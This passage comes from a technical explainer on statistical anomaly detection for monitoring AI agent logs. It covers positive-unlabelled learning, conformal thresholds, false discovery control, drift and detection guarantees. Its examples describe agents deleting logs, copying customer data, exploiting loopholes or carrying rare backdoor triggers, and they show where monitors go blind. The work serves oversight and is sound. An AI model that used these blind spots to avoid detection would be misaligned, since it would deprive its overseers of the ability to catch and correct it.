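The isolation forest's performance fell least, while that of both neural detectors fell a great deal. The support vector machine had an unfair advantage because its settings were chosen using part of the test data, whereas the isolation forest used standard settings. On the colour photographs, Deep SAD had the highest AUC at every level of contamination, although its AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.69.

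Even the 1% level is 100 times the abnormal share in the running example (0.0001), so scattered contamination is probably a minor problem there. The test gives little evidence about masking by a single repeated habit, because the hidden anomalies were of nine kinds.

### Positive-unlabelled learning

An operator with some labelled anomalies can try to subtract the hidden ones. Positive-unlabelled learning trains a detector from examples of one class and an unlabelled mixture of both. In this case "positive" means abnormal, so it is the mirror image of the comparison between vetted and recent logs. Let L(x) be the loss from treating record x as normal. Rearranging the mixture formula gives

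(1 − π) E_0[L] = E_X[L] − π E_1[L]

where the three averages are over normal, unlabelled and abnormal records. Suppose that π is 0.1, the average loss is 2 over the log and 11 over the labelled anomalies. The average over normal records must then be (2 − 1.1)/0.9 = 1, although nobody has labelled a single normal record.

Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Positive-Unlabeled Anomaly Detection for Contaminated Unlabeled Data*, apply this to autoencoders and Deep SVDD. Their objective is

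minimise π A₁ + | U₀ − π A₀ |

A₁ is the average loss from treating the labelled anomalies as abnormal, and A₀ is the average loss from treating them as normal. U₀ is the average loss from treating the unlabelled records as normal. In the Deep SVDD version, the loss from treating a record as normal is its squared distance from the centre, and the loss from treating it as abnormal is the inverse of that squared distance, as in Deep SAD. The absolute value stops a flexible network from driving the difference towards minus infinity.

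They tested the method on eight image collections. For four of them, the training set had 4,500 normal images, 250 hidden anomalies and 250 labelled ones. In all eight, one abnormal kind appeared only in the test. Averaging their results over the eight collections gives these AUCs:

| Detector | Kinds seen in training | Kind not seen |
|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD, no labels | 0.743 | 0.730 |
| Deep SAD | 0.774 | 0.758 |
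| Positive-unlabelled classifier | 0.744 | 0.725 |
| SOEL | 0.815 | 0.785 |
| Positive-unlabelled Deep SVDD | 0.833 | 0.807 |

SOEL is an earlier method that infers which unlabelled records are abnormal while it trains. The new method beat Deep SAD on every collection, for both seen and unseen kinds of anomaly. The plain classifier sometimes did worse than guessing on the unseen kind, with an AUC of 0.45 on one collection. But labels did not always help. On the unseen kind in one set of medical images, an isolation forest, which uses no labels, reached an AUC of 0.96, while the new method reached 0.84.

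These results depend on two favourable conditions. First, the hidden anomalies were of the same kinds as the labelled ones, so the subtraction removed the right records. It won't remove a repeated habit of a kind nobody has labelled. Second, contamination was high, at about 5% in the four collections with 250 hidden anomalies. At π = 0.0001, the formula gives the labelled anomalies so little weight that the method is close to ordinary Deep SVDD. An operator could raise the weight, but the subtraction would then no longer estimate the loss on normal records.

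The method also takes π as known. Takahashi and colleagues found that it worked best when π was set near 0.1 and that it tolerated errors better than SOEL did. Bekker and Davis (2020), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, point out that estimating π from the data takes further assumptions. An unlabelled record may be normal or an anomaly that nobody labelled. If a log of a million records contains 20 labelled anomalies, the labels alone can't show whether reviewers have found 20% of all anomalies (π = 0.0001) or only 2% (π = 0.001).

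Le, Patra and Ben Taieb (2023), in *Anomaly detection with semi-supervised classification based on risk estimators*, add labelled normal records to the calculation. They prove that, for a fixed classifier, the labelled anomalies contribute an error of order π/√k to the estimated risk, where π is the proportion of anomalies and k is the number labelled. When π is 0.0001, this error is tiny even with ten labelled anomalies. That is only limited reassurance, because the risk, like accuracy, hardly changes when a detector misses anomalies this rare.

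### Feeding back reviewers' verdicts

Reviewers produce new labels every day. The operator can add confirmed anomalies to the abnormal examples in Deep SAD and false alarms to the normal ones, then retrain. The operator can also search old logs for records nearly identical to a confirmed anomaly and remove them before retraining, which could eliminate a cluster of 1,000 at once. But a masked cluster triggers no alarms, so somebody has to find the first example another way.

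Most positive-unlabelled methods assume that the labelled anomalies are a random sample of all anomalies. Bekker and Davis describe what happens when they are not. If e(x) is the probability that an abnormal record x receives a label, and c is the average of e(x) over all abnormal records, the labelled anomalies have density

e(x) p1(x) / c

When reviewers read only alarms, e(x) is zero for every record below the threshold. Suppose that each day an agent deletes logs in 80 abnormal trajectories and copies customer data in 20. The detector catches 90% of the deletions and 5% of the copies, so reviewers confirm 72 deletions and one copy. Copying makes up 20% of the anomalies but about 1% of the labels. A detector retrained on these labels may get better at finding deletions and worse at finding copies, which would make the next round of labels even more one-sided.

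Every labelled anomaly raised an alarm, so the detection rate measured on them is 100%, while the true rate is 73%. If reviewers had labelled every kind of record with some known probability e(x) above zero, the operator could correct this bias by weighting each label by 1/e(x). Weighting cannot correct for records that had no chance of being labelled.

Reviewers therefore need to read some records that raised no alarm. Sampling these at random is inefficient, because only 27 of the roughly 990,000 trajectories a day that raise no alarm are abnormal. Reading 1,000 a day would find one about every five weeks. If half of the missed anomalies were among the 10,000 highest-scoring trajectories below the threshold, reading a random 1,000 of those would find one or two a day, and each would represent about ten missed anomalies in that group. A smaller random sample of the rest would still be necessary,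 since some anomalies have ordinary scores. Deliberate tests and incidents reported by outsiders also provide labels that don't depend on what the detector already finds.

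## How is the alarm threshold set, and what does it guarantee?

An operator can set the threshold by scoring normal records that the detector has never seen and choosing a value that few of them exceed. If future normal records are like these, few of them will cause false alarms. This holds even for a poor detector, but it doesn't limit how many anomalies the detector misses.

The records kept back for this purpose are called the calibration set. Suppose it contains 9,999 records and the operator wants a false positive rate of 1%. The operator sets the threshold at the 100th highest score in the set, and any new record that scores higher raises an alarm.

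Training records can't be reused for calibration, because a detector fits them more closely than it fits new records. In an extreme case, KNN with k = 1, each training record is its own nearest neighbour, so all of them score 0, and a threshold of 0 would raise an alarm on practically every new record. An autoencoder has a milder version of this problem, since it usually rebuilds its training records more accurately than new ones. In *Learning Minimum Volume Sets and Anomaly Detectors from KNN Graphs*, Root, Saligrama and Qian (2018) split the normal records into two halves to keep the distances they compare independent. They prove that their estimate of how extreme a record is becomes exact as the log grows, but the proof gives no guarantee for a log of any particular size.

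### The conformal p-value

Conformal inference provides a guarantee for a finite calibration set. If the n calibration records have scores s_1, …, s_n, the conformal p-value of a new record x is

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores s_i ≥ s(x)) / (n + 1)

and the detector raises an alarm when p(x) ≤ α. With n = 9,999 and α = 0.01, it does so when at most 99 calibration records score at least as high as x, which is the same rule as before.

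The proof assumes that a new normal record and the calibration records are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally probable. Independent draws from the same P0 are exchangeable. If no two of the n + 1 scores are equal, the new record is therefore equally likely to have any rank from first to last. Its p-value is at most α only if it ranks among the top α(n + 1), which in the example is the top 100 of 10,000. The probability of such a rank is at most α. Ties can only raise the p-value, which makes false alarms rarer.

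The argument applies to any detector whose scoring rule was fixed before calibration. Even a detector that scored records at random would meet the guarantee, but it would catch only 1% of anomalies at a false positive rate of 1%. The probability that a record is normal depends on π and P1, so it is not the same as the p-value.

No p-value can be lower than 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration records, so with fewer than 9,999 records the detector can never raise an alarm at a false positive rate of 0.0001. Even 9,999 may be too few, because the guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) describes how far the false positive rate for one set can stray from the target, α. The spread of that rate, relative to α, is about 1/√(nα). With 9,999 records and α = 0.0001,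 the spread is about 100%, and roughly one calibration set in seven gives a rate more than twice the target. With a million records, the spread is about 10%.

Bates and colleagues also derive larger, adjusted p-values that are valid for at least 90% of calibration sets, or another percentage the operator chooses. With 1,000 calibration records, the adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038 and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046. At α = 0.0001, the adjustment would raise the minimum size of the calibration set from 9,999 to about 46,000.

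Thresholds are also harder to set precisely when a detector produces only a few different scores, because no threshold can separate items with the same score. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) tested thresholds for language models that screened emails for phishing and spam, with a target false positive rate of 1%. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o produced only 10 or 11 different scores. An ordinary threshold chosen on a validation set gave Claude Sonnet 4 a false positive rate of 4.0%. A conformal threshold based on 2,000 legitimate emails reduced this to 0.8%, but it also reduced the detection rate from 94% to 88%. For GPT-4o, the detection rate fell from 89% to 56%. For a fine-tuned model with 1,176 different scores, the two kinds of threshold gave similar false positive rates, 0.8% and 0.6%.

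The gap for Claude probably reflects how the ordinary threshold handled ties. The validation set had 1,705 legitimate emails, so chance is very unlikely to have raised the rate from 1% to 4%. An operator who asks a language model to rate trajectories should therefore make the ratings finer-grained before worrying about the type of threshold. When Bista and colleagues let GPT-4o's answers vary at random and averaged three runs, the number of distinct scores rose from 33 to 105 and the detection rate from 29% to 73%, at nearly the same false positive rate.

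### Controlling the share of false alarms

A fixed α limits the fraction of normal records that raise an alarm, but most alarms can still be false when anomalies are rare. The operator can instead limit the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of alarms that are false. The standard method is the Benjamini-Hochberg rule. For m records and a target of q, it sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and finds the largest k for which

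k-th lowest p-value ≤ qk/m

It then raises an alarm for the k records with the lowest p-values. If nearly all m records are normal, about mt of them have p-values below t by chance. The estimated share of false alarms is therefore mt/k, which the rule keeps at or below q.

Conformal p-values that share one calibration set are not independent. If the calibration scores happen to be low, every new record looks more extreme than it should. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini-Hochberg rule still keeps the FDR at or below (1 − π)q, again averaged over calibration sets, because the p-values tend to rise and fall together. The proof requires the normal records to be independent of one another and of the calibration set, but anomalies may depend on one another.

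Some other tests do fail. Fisher's method combines many p-values to judge whether a batch contains any anomalies. When the batch is three times as large as the calibration set, the test's false alarm rate is about 20% instead of the nominal 5%.

Suppose that the company in the running example wants at least half of its alarms to be correct (q = 0.5) and tests one million trajectories. If the rule is to raise 100 alarms, the 100th lowest p-value must be at most

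0.5 × 100 / 1,000,000 = 0.00005

This takes at least 19,999 calibration records, because the lowest possible p-value with n records is 1/(n + 1). A single alarm would need a p-value of 0.0000005, and therefore about two million records. The detector with Gaussian scores and an AUC of 0.99 raises about 41 alarms a day at a precision of one half, so it would need about 49,000 records.

Mary and Roquain (2021), in *Semi-supervised multiple testing*, reached the same scale with a different argument. They found that the rule works nearly as well as if P0 were known once the calibration set has about m/(qk) records, where k is the number of detectable anomalies. They also proved that, without favourable assumptions about the anomalies, no other procedure can match that performance with far fewer than m calibration records. One of their applications was a search for faint galaxies with 3.3 million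 tests and about as many calibration records.

The minimum of 19,999 calibration records also gives very unstable results. All 100 alarms would have to score higher than every calibration record. On average, 50 of the million normal trajectories would do so, but for one calibration set in twenty the number would be above 150. If fewer than 100 trajectories, normal or not, scored that high, there would be no alarms. The FDR is an average in which a day without alarms counts as having no false ones, so it can meet its target even if well over half the alarms are false on the days that have any. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) seeks limits on the false share of the alarms actually raised, rather than on the average.

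Even a few hidden anomalies in the calibration set can make the rule miss new ones, although false alarms stay under control. A set of 19,999 unreviewed records contains two anomalies on average. If both have extreme scores, a new anomaly that scores just below them has a p-value of at least 0.00015, and the rule would need 300 alarms instead of 100 before it could flag that record. Reviewers can fix most of this by reading only the highest-scoring calibration records and removing those that are truly abnormal. Removing strange but legitimate records as well would lower the threshold and cause more false alarms.

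Bates and colleagues tested the rule on seven datasets with an isolation forest, a target FDR of 20% and at most 2,000 calibration records. They also used a standard correction for the share of normal records. One in ten test records was an outlier. This table gives results for five of the datasets, where the "unlucky" FDR is the level that one operator in ten would exceed:

| Dataset | Unlucky FDR, ordinary p-values | Unlucky FDR, adjusted p-values | Detection rate, ordinary | Detection rate, adjusted |
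|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 23% | 20% | 98% | 98% |
| Credit card fraud | 23% | 20% | 68% | 61% |
| Digits | 27% | 17% | 42% | 10% |
| Mammography | 29% | 17% | 18% | 6% |
| ALOI | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The adjustment makes the detector miss almost no additional anomalies when they are obvious, but many more when they are subtle. On the ALOI dataset, the false discovery rate is far below its target, but the detector finds almost none of the outliers.

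### What breaks the guarantee

Normal behaviour changes when the company updates the model, adds a tool or gains new users, and old calibration records are then no longer exchangeable with new ones. Bista and colleagues show that the false positive rate is at most α + ε, where ε is the total variation distance between old and new normal behaviour. This distance is the largest difference between the old and new probabilities of any set of records. Suppose that one normal trajectory in a thousand uses a new tool, and nothing else has changed. With α = 0.0001, the false positive rate could rise to 0.0011, which would raise the number of false alarms from 100 to 1,100 a day. The same change could raise the rate of a detector with a 5% target only to 5.1%.

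Some changes have a milder effect. When Bista and colleagues calibrated on legitimate emails from one collection and tested on another, the fine-tuned model's false positive rate was 2.1% instead of the intended 1%, and GPT-4o's was 1.7% in one direction. Claude's stayed below 1% in both directions. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) warns that changes can also come from outside the company, since a vendor's update can alter a tool's meaning or output format and make recalibration necessary.

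*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed alarms for drifting conversations on GPT-4o-mini, then applied them unchanged to two other models. On one model, one threshold rule raised alarms in 11 of 18 drifting dialogues and 6 of 12 stable ones. On the other, it raised alarms in 16 of the drifting dialogues and 3 of the stable ones. In a separate test with thresholds calibrated to a 5% false alarm rate, the best detector caught only 7% of the changes. Calibration can therefore show that a detector caught changes only because its threshold allowed too many false alarms.

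Dependence between the steps of a trajectory can be just as harmful. Suppose an operator calibrates on 10,000 steps from 200 trajectories of 50 steps each and, as an extreme case, all the steps in a trajectory have the same score. A new normal trajectory has a 1 in 201 chance of scoring higher than all 200. If it does, each of its steps has a p-value of 1/10,001 and raises an alarm at α = 0.0001. The false positive rate is therefore about 0.005, fifty times the target, because the 10,000 steps amount to only 200 independent records. The operator can avoid this by giving each trajectory one score, such as that of its most unusual step, and calibrating on whole trajectories. Trajectories that repeat the same task, or come from agents that exchange messages, may still depend on one another.

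Calibration also has to use the same calculation as the detector. *Recursive Governance* (2026) describes a drift alarm that compares the average embedding of an agent's 100 most recent reasoning traces with a reference. A threshold calibrated by splitting 500 validation traces in half had a nominal false alarm rate of 5%, but an unchanged agent exceeded it about 90% of the time, because averages over 100 traces fluctuate more than averages over 250. Calibrating on resampled windows of 100 traces removed the error.

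Operators can also break the guarantee by adjusting the detector after seeing its alarms. If they run 20 detectors on today's log, each at α = 0.0001, and keep whichever produces the most interesting alarms, the probability that at least one flags a given normal record can be as high as 0.002. Bista and colleagues recommend fixing the whole scoring procedure, then calibrating it on separate normal records, and only then using it. An operator who wants to choose the threshold later can use the adjusted p-values of Bates and colleagues, which bound the false positive rate for all thresholds at once.

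### Recalibration and other remedies

The simplest remedy is to recalibrate after every change. A company with a million trajectories a day collects 20,000 in half an hour, although half an hour is a poor sample of a day's work. Reviewing all 20,000 would take nearly 1,700 hours, so reviewers would again read only the highest-scoring ones. The greater risk is that the new calibration set includes unwanted behaviour introduced by the new model. If 100 of the 20,000 trajectories show this behaviour and score highest, similar trajectories will no longer raise alarms at α = 0.0001. Comparing the new trajectories with the old ones before accepting them can reveal such a cluster.

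Setting a separate threshold for each task keeps the false positive rate stable when the mix of tasks changes. It also keeps false alarms from concentrating in one unusual kind of work, as they can under a single threshold. But each task needs its own calibration set, so 20 tasks at α = 0.0001 need at least 200,000 records in total. *GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) used separate calibration for each type of claim, with the Benjamini-Hochberg rule, to check messages between agents that run a simulated power grid. On steps without injected errors, the false alarm rate stayed within 0.17 percentage points of its target. An error of 0.17 points is acceptable for a target of 5%, but it is 17 times a target of 0.01%. The method missed most outdated but coherent messages and most forecast errors at a single point in the grid.

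Monitoring each group separately also helps an operator notice drift. *DriftGuard* (2026) reports that, in tests on toxic-comment moderation, a global drift measure reached only 0.08, below its alarm level of 0.30, while narrower monitors for attacks on identity groups and for likely misses both raised alarms.

If only the mix of inputs has changed, the operator can keep the old calibration records and weight them. Each record gets the weight w(x) = p0′(x)/p0(x), the density ratio of new to old normal behaviour, and the p-value becomes

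p(x) = (w(x) + total weight of calibration records with s_i ≥ s(x)) / (w(x) + total weight of all calibration records)

Suppose coding grows from 10% to 50% of an agent's tasks and refunds shrink from 90% to 50%. Each coding record then gets a weight of 5 and each refund record 0.56. With 9,999 calibration records, the lowest possible p-value for a coding trajectory rises from 0.0001 to about 0.0005, so the operator needs about five times as many records to flag a coding trajectory at α = 0.0001. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026) discusses a randomised p-value without this lower limit. But randomness adds no information about which records are abnormal, and the same trajectory could raise an alarm on one run and not on the next.

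Weighting can't help with a new tool, because the old records contain no examples of its normal use. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) stresses that the method needs overlap between old and new behaviour, and that a few records with very large weights make it unstable. The weights also have to be estimated, usually from a recent log that may contain anomalies. If many agents have begun to exploit the same loophole, the weights will shift as if the exploit were a growing kind of normal work, which will raise the exploit's p-values.

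Weighting also makes the FDR harder to control, because the weighted p-values may no longer have the form of dependence that the Benjamini-Hochberg rule allows. *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values* (2023) therefore proposes a different selection rule with a proven limit on the FDR. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) obtains a similar guarantee by replacing p-values with another measure of evidence, called e-values. *Almost Controlled* (2026) examines whether the Benjamini-Hochberg rule also works with weighted p-values.

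An operator can use sequential conformal tests to decide when to recalibrate. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han et al., 2025) explains these tests as a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The wealth starts at 1. As each record arrives, the test ranks it among the earlier ones to obtain a p-value and multiplies the wealth by, for example, 1.5 − p. A p-value of 0.1 multiplies it by 1.4 and a p-value of 0.9 by 0.6. If nothing has changed, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the expected wealth stays at 1. The probability that the wealth ever reaches c is then at most 1/c. An operator who recalibrates when it reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever doing so needlessly, however often they check.

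Large changes show up quickly. If a new model version moved all the p-values into the lower half of their range, a bettor starting at 1 would typically reach 100 after about 21 records. A new tool used in one trajectory in a thousand would have almost no effect on this bet, even though it could multiply the false positive rate by 11 at α = 0.0001. An operator who needs such a low rate would have to bet specifically on very small p-values. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) notes that the evidence can also fade, because records from after the change gradually join the comparison set and new ones stop looking unusual.

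Prinster and colleagues combine the bets with weighted p-values, so that the test adapts to mild changes and raises an alarm only for changes that weighting can't correct. In their example of a model that predicts sepsis, a shift towards younger patients, who are well represented in the old data, doesn't raise an alarm, but a shift to much older patients does. Their test needs the true outcome for each patient. For most agent trajectories, nobody finds out whether the behaviour was acceptable unless a reviewer reads the log.

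## Can the detection of unforeseen kinds of anomaly be guaranteed?

An operator can guarantee a detection rate only by assuming something about the abnormal records. For example, the operator could assume that future anomalies follow the same distribution as those already in a recent log, or that anomalies lie a minimum distance from all normal behaviour, but the operator can't confirm either assumption from logs. Without any such assumption, a detector that accepts most normal records might miss some unforeseen kind of anomaly every time.

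### Closed sets, open sets and open space risk

A classifier built on the closed-set assumption treats the kinds of record in its training data as the only ones that exist, so it has to assign every new record to one of them. Under the open-set assumption, new kinds can appear, and the system needs a way to reject them. Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, a computer vision paper, measured how far a problem departs from the closed case:

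openness = 1 − √(2 × training kinds / (test kinds + target kinds))

The target kinds are the ones the system has to recognise. If a system trains on 10 kinds, has to recognise those 10 and meets 40 in use, its openness is 1 − √(20/50), or 37%. If it meets only the original 10, its openness is zero. The operator of an AI agent can't calculate openness, because nobody knows how many kinds of behaviour future logs will contain.

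Boult et al. argue in *Learning and the Unknown* that unknown inputs need not appear uncertain to a learning system. The common remedy of rejecting records about which the classifier is uncertain can therefore miss them. In the earlier example, an ordinary classifier trained on anomalies around 4 gave a new kind of anomaly at −6 a higher probability of being normal than it gave a typical normal record.

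The classifier made this mistake because it accepted everything on one side of a boundary, however far from the training data. Scheirer and colleagues call the region far from all training records open space. They argue that a classifier has no good basis for assigning any known label there, and they define the risk of doing so as

open space risk = volume of open space accepted / total volume accepted

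Both volumes are measured inside a large ball, since they could otherwise be infinite. In the example, the classifier accepts every value below 2. Suppose that nearly all training records lie between −4 and 8 and that the ball runs from −100 to 100. The classifier then accepts a length of 102, of which the 96 below −4 is open space, so its open space risk is 94%. A level-set detector that accepts only values from −1.96 to 1.96 has a risk of zero.

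Scheirer and colleagues propose choosing the classifier that minimises open space risk plus a weighted measure of error on the training data. Their method starts with a linear support vector machine and adds a second, parallel plane on the far side of the known class, which turns the accepted half-space into a slab. This removes much of the open space, but the slab still extends without limit in every direction along the planes.

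Low open space risk also provides less assurance than it may seem to. The risk is measured by volume, so it shares the weaknesses of assuming that anomalies are uniformly distributed, and it changes with the representation. It also does not cover anomalies close to normal records, because these lie outside open space. Boult et al. report that many later algorithms provably bound the risk from unknown classes, but judge current techniques insufficient for unknown inputs, especially in deep networks.

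### A threshold with a guaranteed detection rate

*Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) presents a way to guarantee the detection rate, where "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct". The method needs a vetted log of normal records, a recent unlabelled log that contains some anomalies, and the fraction π of the recent log that is anomalous.

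For any score x, let F₀(x), F_a(x) and F_m(x) be the fractions of normal, abnormal and recent records that score x or lower. The recent log is a mixture, so F_m = (1 − π)F₀ + πF_a. Solving for the unknown term gives

F_a(x) = (F_m(x) − (1 − π)F₀(x)) / π

The operator can therefore work out how anomalies score without identifying a single one. Suppose that π is 0.01, and that 99% of vetted records and 98.06% of recent ones score x or lower. Then F_a(x) is (0.9806 − 0.9801)/0.01 = 0.05, so a threshold at x would miss 5% of the anomalies. The algorithm has four steps:

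1. Train any anomaly detector on the vetted log and use it to score both logs.
2. Calculate F₀ and F_m at every observed score.
3. Use the formula to estimate F_a.
4. Set the threshold at the highest observed score where the estimate of F_a is at most q, the fraction of anomalies the operator is willing to miss.

The guarantee holds however bad the detector is, but a worse detector forces the algorithm to flag more records. With random scores, it would have to flag about 95% of all records to catch 95% of the anomalies. A conformal threshold instead limits false alarms and leaves the detection rate uncertain.

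Dividing by π magnifies sampling errors. In the example, if the measured value of F_m were 98.16% instead of 98.06%, the estimated fraction of missed anomalies would rise from 5% to 15%. Theorem 1 states how many records are enough to control this. If each log has n records and

n > ½ ln(2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))) × (1/ε)² × ((2 − π)/π)²

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the threshold catches at least a fraction 1 − q − ε of the anomalies. The proof uses a standard inequality that limits how far an observed curve such as F_m can stray from the true one at any point, whatever the distribution. To keep the error in F_a below ε, both observed curves have to be accurate to within επ/(2 − π).

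With ε = δ = 0.05 and q = 0.05, the operator can be 95% confident of catching at least 90% of the anomalies. At π = 0.01, this takes about 35 million records in each log. At π = 0.0001, both curves have to be accurate to 2.5 parts in a million, which takes about 350 billion records. The company in the running example, with a million trajectories a day, would need more than 950 years to collect them.

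### How loose the bound is

Liu and colleagues tested the algorithm on artificial records with nine Gaussian features. In the anomalies, three or four randomly chosen features had a mean of 3 instead of 0, so the anomalies did not form one tight cluster. An isolation forest scored the records, the target detection rate was 95%, and each experiment ran 100 times. The last column gives the number of records that the theorem would require to guarantee what 95 of the 100 runs achieved:

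| Abnormal share | Records in each log | Average detection rate | Average false positive rate | False positive rate at the ideal threshold | Records the theorem requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 71% | 3.3% | 5.2% | 275,000 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 92% | 5.4% | 1.4% | 9.3 million |
| 10% | 10,000 | 95% | 2.7% | 1.4% | 860,000 |
| 50% | 10,000 | 95% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 380,000 |

The theorem requires about 930 times as many records as the 10,000-record experiment used when the abnormal share is 1%, and 38 times as many when it is 50%. Even if the bound were 1,000 times too high at π = 0.0001, the company would need 350 million recent trajectories, nearly a year's worth, and the same number of vetted ones.

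The average detection rate fell short of the target when anomalies were rare. This is partly because the rule picks the highest score that qualifies, so it tends to pick one where chance has made the estimate of F_a too low. Liu and colleagues tried correcting the estimate so that it never decreased as the score rose. For the 1% share and 10,000 records, this raised the detection rate to 98% but also raised the false positive rate to 50%.

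The number of records needed in practice depends heavily on the detector's false positive rate. Suppose a detector has a threshold fixed in advance, a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It raises about 10,000 alarms in a log of a million vetted records, and about 10,089 in a log of a million recent records, 100 of which are abnormal. The method estimates the detection rate from the difference, but the standard error of that difference is about 142 alarms, which is more than the number of anomalies. If the false positive rate is 0.01% instead, the counts are about 100 and 190, with a standard error of 17, so the estimated detection rate is 90%, give or take 17 percentage points. Reducing that error to three points would take about 32 million records in each log, compared with 2.2 billion at the 1% false positive rate.

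On six standard datasets, with abnormal shares of 10% or more, the false positive rate was between 3.6% and 26.9%. The detection rate was very close to 95% on the three datasets with the most records. Liu and colleagues conclude that very large logs are needed where anomalies are rare, as in fraud detection. They suggest enriching the recent log with anomalies where possible, since the threshold stays valid even if π differs in future logs. An operator could do this by studying only a riskier group of agents, but the normal records in both logs would have to come from that group, and its anomalies would have to score like those of other agents.

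### The two assumptions behind the guarantee

The algorithm takes π as given. If the operator knows only an upper bound π′, Liu and colleagues prove that the detection guarantee still holds, provided anomalies tend to score higher than normal records at every threshold. However, using π′ raises the false positive rate. In their tests, overstating π by up to one percentage point raised the detection rate by 1 to 5 points and the false positive rate by 1 to 34 points.

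The effect can be worse when anomalies are rare, because a small absolute error in π can be a large relative one. Suppose that a log contains 100 anomalies but the operator's upper bound implies 200. The algorithm then treats 100 normal records as if they were abnormal. To catch 95% of the supposed 200, it has to catch at least 90 of these 100, which it can do only by flagging at least 90% of all normal records. With unlimited data, the false positive rate is at least

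1 − qπ′ / (π′ − π)

For q = 0.05, this minimum disappears only if π′ is no more than about 5% above the true π. At π = 0.0001, the operator would have to know that the share is at most 0.000105.

The other assumption is that future anomalies come from the same distribution P1 as those already in the recent log. The method therefore needs every kind of anomaly to be present in that log, though not labelled. Suppose a threshold catches 95% of the anomalies in this month's log, but next month half of all anomalies are of a new kind that always scores below it. The detection rate falls to 47.5%, and the operator could not have predicted this from this month's log. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee of this form makes no sense in adversarial settings, where an attacker can choose anomalies that the detector misses. The guarantee also fails under the open-set assumption, which allows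 for new kinds of anomaly.

### What logs can show about the abnormal share

Blanchard and colleagues showed in 2010 that no method can provide a tight upper bound on π without further assumptions. Liu and colleagues later left finding such a bound as an open problem, which they believed could be solved.

A lower bound is easier. For any detector f, let α(f) be the fraction of vetted records it flags and U(f) the fraction of recent records it leaves unflagged. The unflagged recent records include all the normal ones that it leaves unflagged, so U(f) is at least (1 − π)(1 − α(f)). Rearranging gives Theorem 6:

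π ≥ 1 − U(f) / (1 − α(f))

The best detector for this purpose accepts only behaviour that never appears in abnormal records. In the earlier example with refunds, database exports and requests in rare languages, the rare-language requests never appeared in abnormal trajectories. They made up 1% of vetted records and 0.99% of recent ones, so a detector that accepted only these requests would give π ≥ 1 − 0.0099/0.01 = 1%, which was the true share.

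Even with unlimited data, the comparison can't count anomalies that look exactly like normal behaviour in the log. If half of all abnormal trajectories do, it can count only the other half. Blanchard and colleagues therefore define π as the smallest share of abnormal trajectories that could explain the difference between the two logs, and call an abnormal distribution "proper" if it isn't partly made up of P0.

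Theorem 7 allows for sampling error by widening U(f) and α(f) with margins that hold for every detector in a set at once. If the resulting lower bound is above zero, the operator can conclude, with the chosen confidence, that the recent log contains anomalies (Corollary 11). The margins are so wide that, for a set of detectors with VC dimension 2 and 95% confidence, each log would need about 200 billion records before the bound could exceed zero at π = 0.0001.

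An operator who fixes a single detector in advance needs far fewer. With a false positive rate of 0.01%, the 190 alarms in the recent log exceed the 100 in the vetted log by more than five standard errors, so the difference is almost certainly real. This excess gives a lower bound on π of about 0.00006 with 95% confidence. With a false positive rate of 1%, the difference of 89 alarms could easily be due to chance. Even a clear excess could come from a harmless change in normal behaviour rather than from anomalies.

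The excess depends on the product of the abnormal share, π, and the detection rate, so it doesn't give an upper bound. Ninety additional alarms per million records could come from detecting 90% of 100 anomalies or 9% of 1,000. An operator who knew either π or the detection rate could calculate the other, as Liu and colleagues do from π, but the logs alone don't provide either value.

Theorem 9 is the general form of this limit. No method can give an upper bound on π, except the trivial π ≤ 1, that holds with the stated confidence for all distributions. The theorem applies to distributions of normal behaviour in which some behaviours are arbitrarily rare, which includes any distribution with a continuous part.

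The proof constructs a second explanation for the same data. Suppose a million recent trajectories all look normal. They may have come from P0, or from a process that behaves just like P0 except that it never does one particular thing that normal agents do once in a billion trajectories. This second process is a proper abnormal distribution, so if it produced the data, π = 1. A million trajectories from P0 would include the rare behaviour with a probability of only 0.1%, so the logs almost always look the same either way. Any method that gives an upper bound on π below 1 when the data come from P0 would therefore nearly always give that bound when they come from the second process, where it is wrong.

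A process this close to normal is often harmless, and the theorem doesn't imply that such processes are likely. But an operator can't use the log to distinguish harmless differences of this size from harmful ones. If a backdoor's trigger appears once in a billion trajectories, a log of a million will almost certainly contain no sign of it.

Blanchard and colleagues also prove that, for any estimator of π and any log size, some pair of distributions makes the average error at least 1/6 (Corollary 10). Yet one estimator they describe converges to the true π for every pair as the logs grow (Theorem 8). The two results are consistent because the number of records this estimator needs depends on the distributions, which the operator doesn't know.

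An upper bound is possible if the number of possible records is finite, because no normal behaviour is then arbitrarily rare. Texts of limited length technically meet this condition, but even 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 allow about 10⁴⁷⁰ different texts. An upper bound is also possible if the operator knows of a kind of work that abnormal trajectories never include, since that work's share of the log is multiplied by exactly 1 − π. But this change is hard to measure. Even if the work made up 90% of a million records in each log, the standard error of the estimate of π would be about 0.0005, or five times the π in the running example.

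The remaining option is to have people read a random sample. To bring an upper bound on π within 5% of the truth, they would have to find about 1,000 anomalies, which at π = 0.0001 means reading ten million trajectories. At five minutes each, that would take over 800,000 hours. The company could then use the labelled anomalies to measure its detection rate directly, without the algorithm.

### When normal records alone are enough

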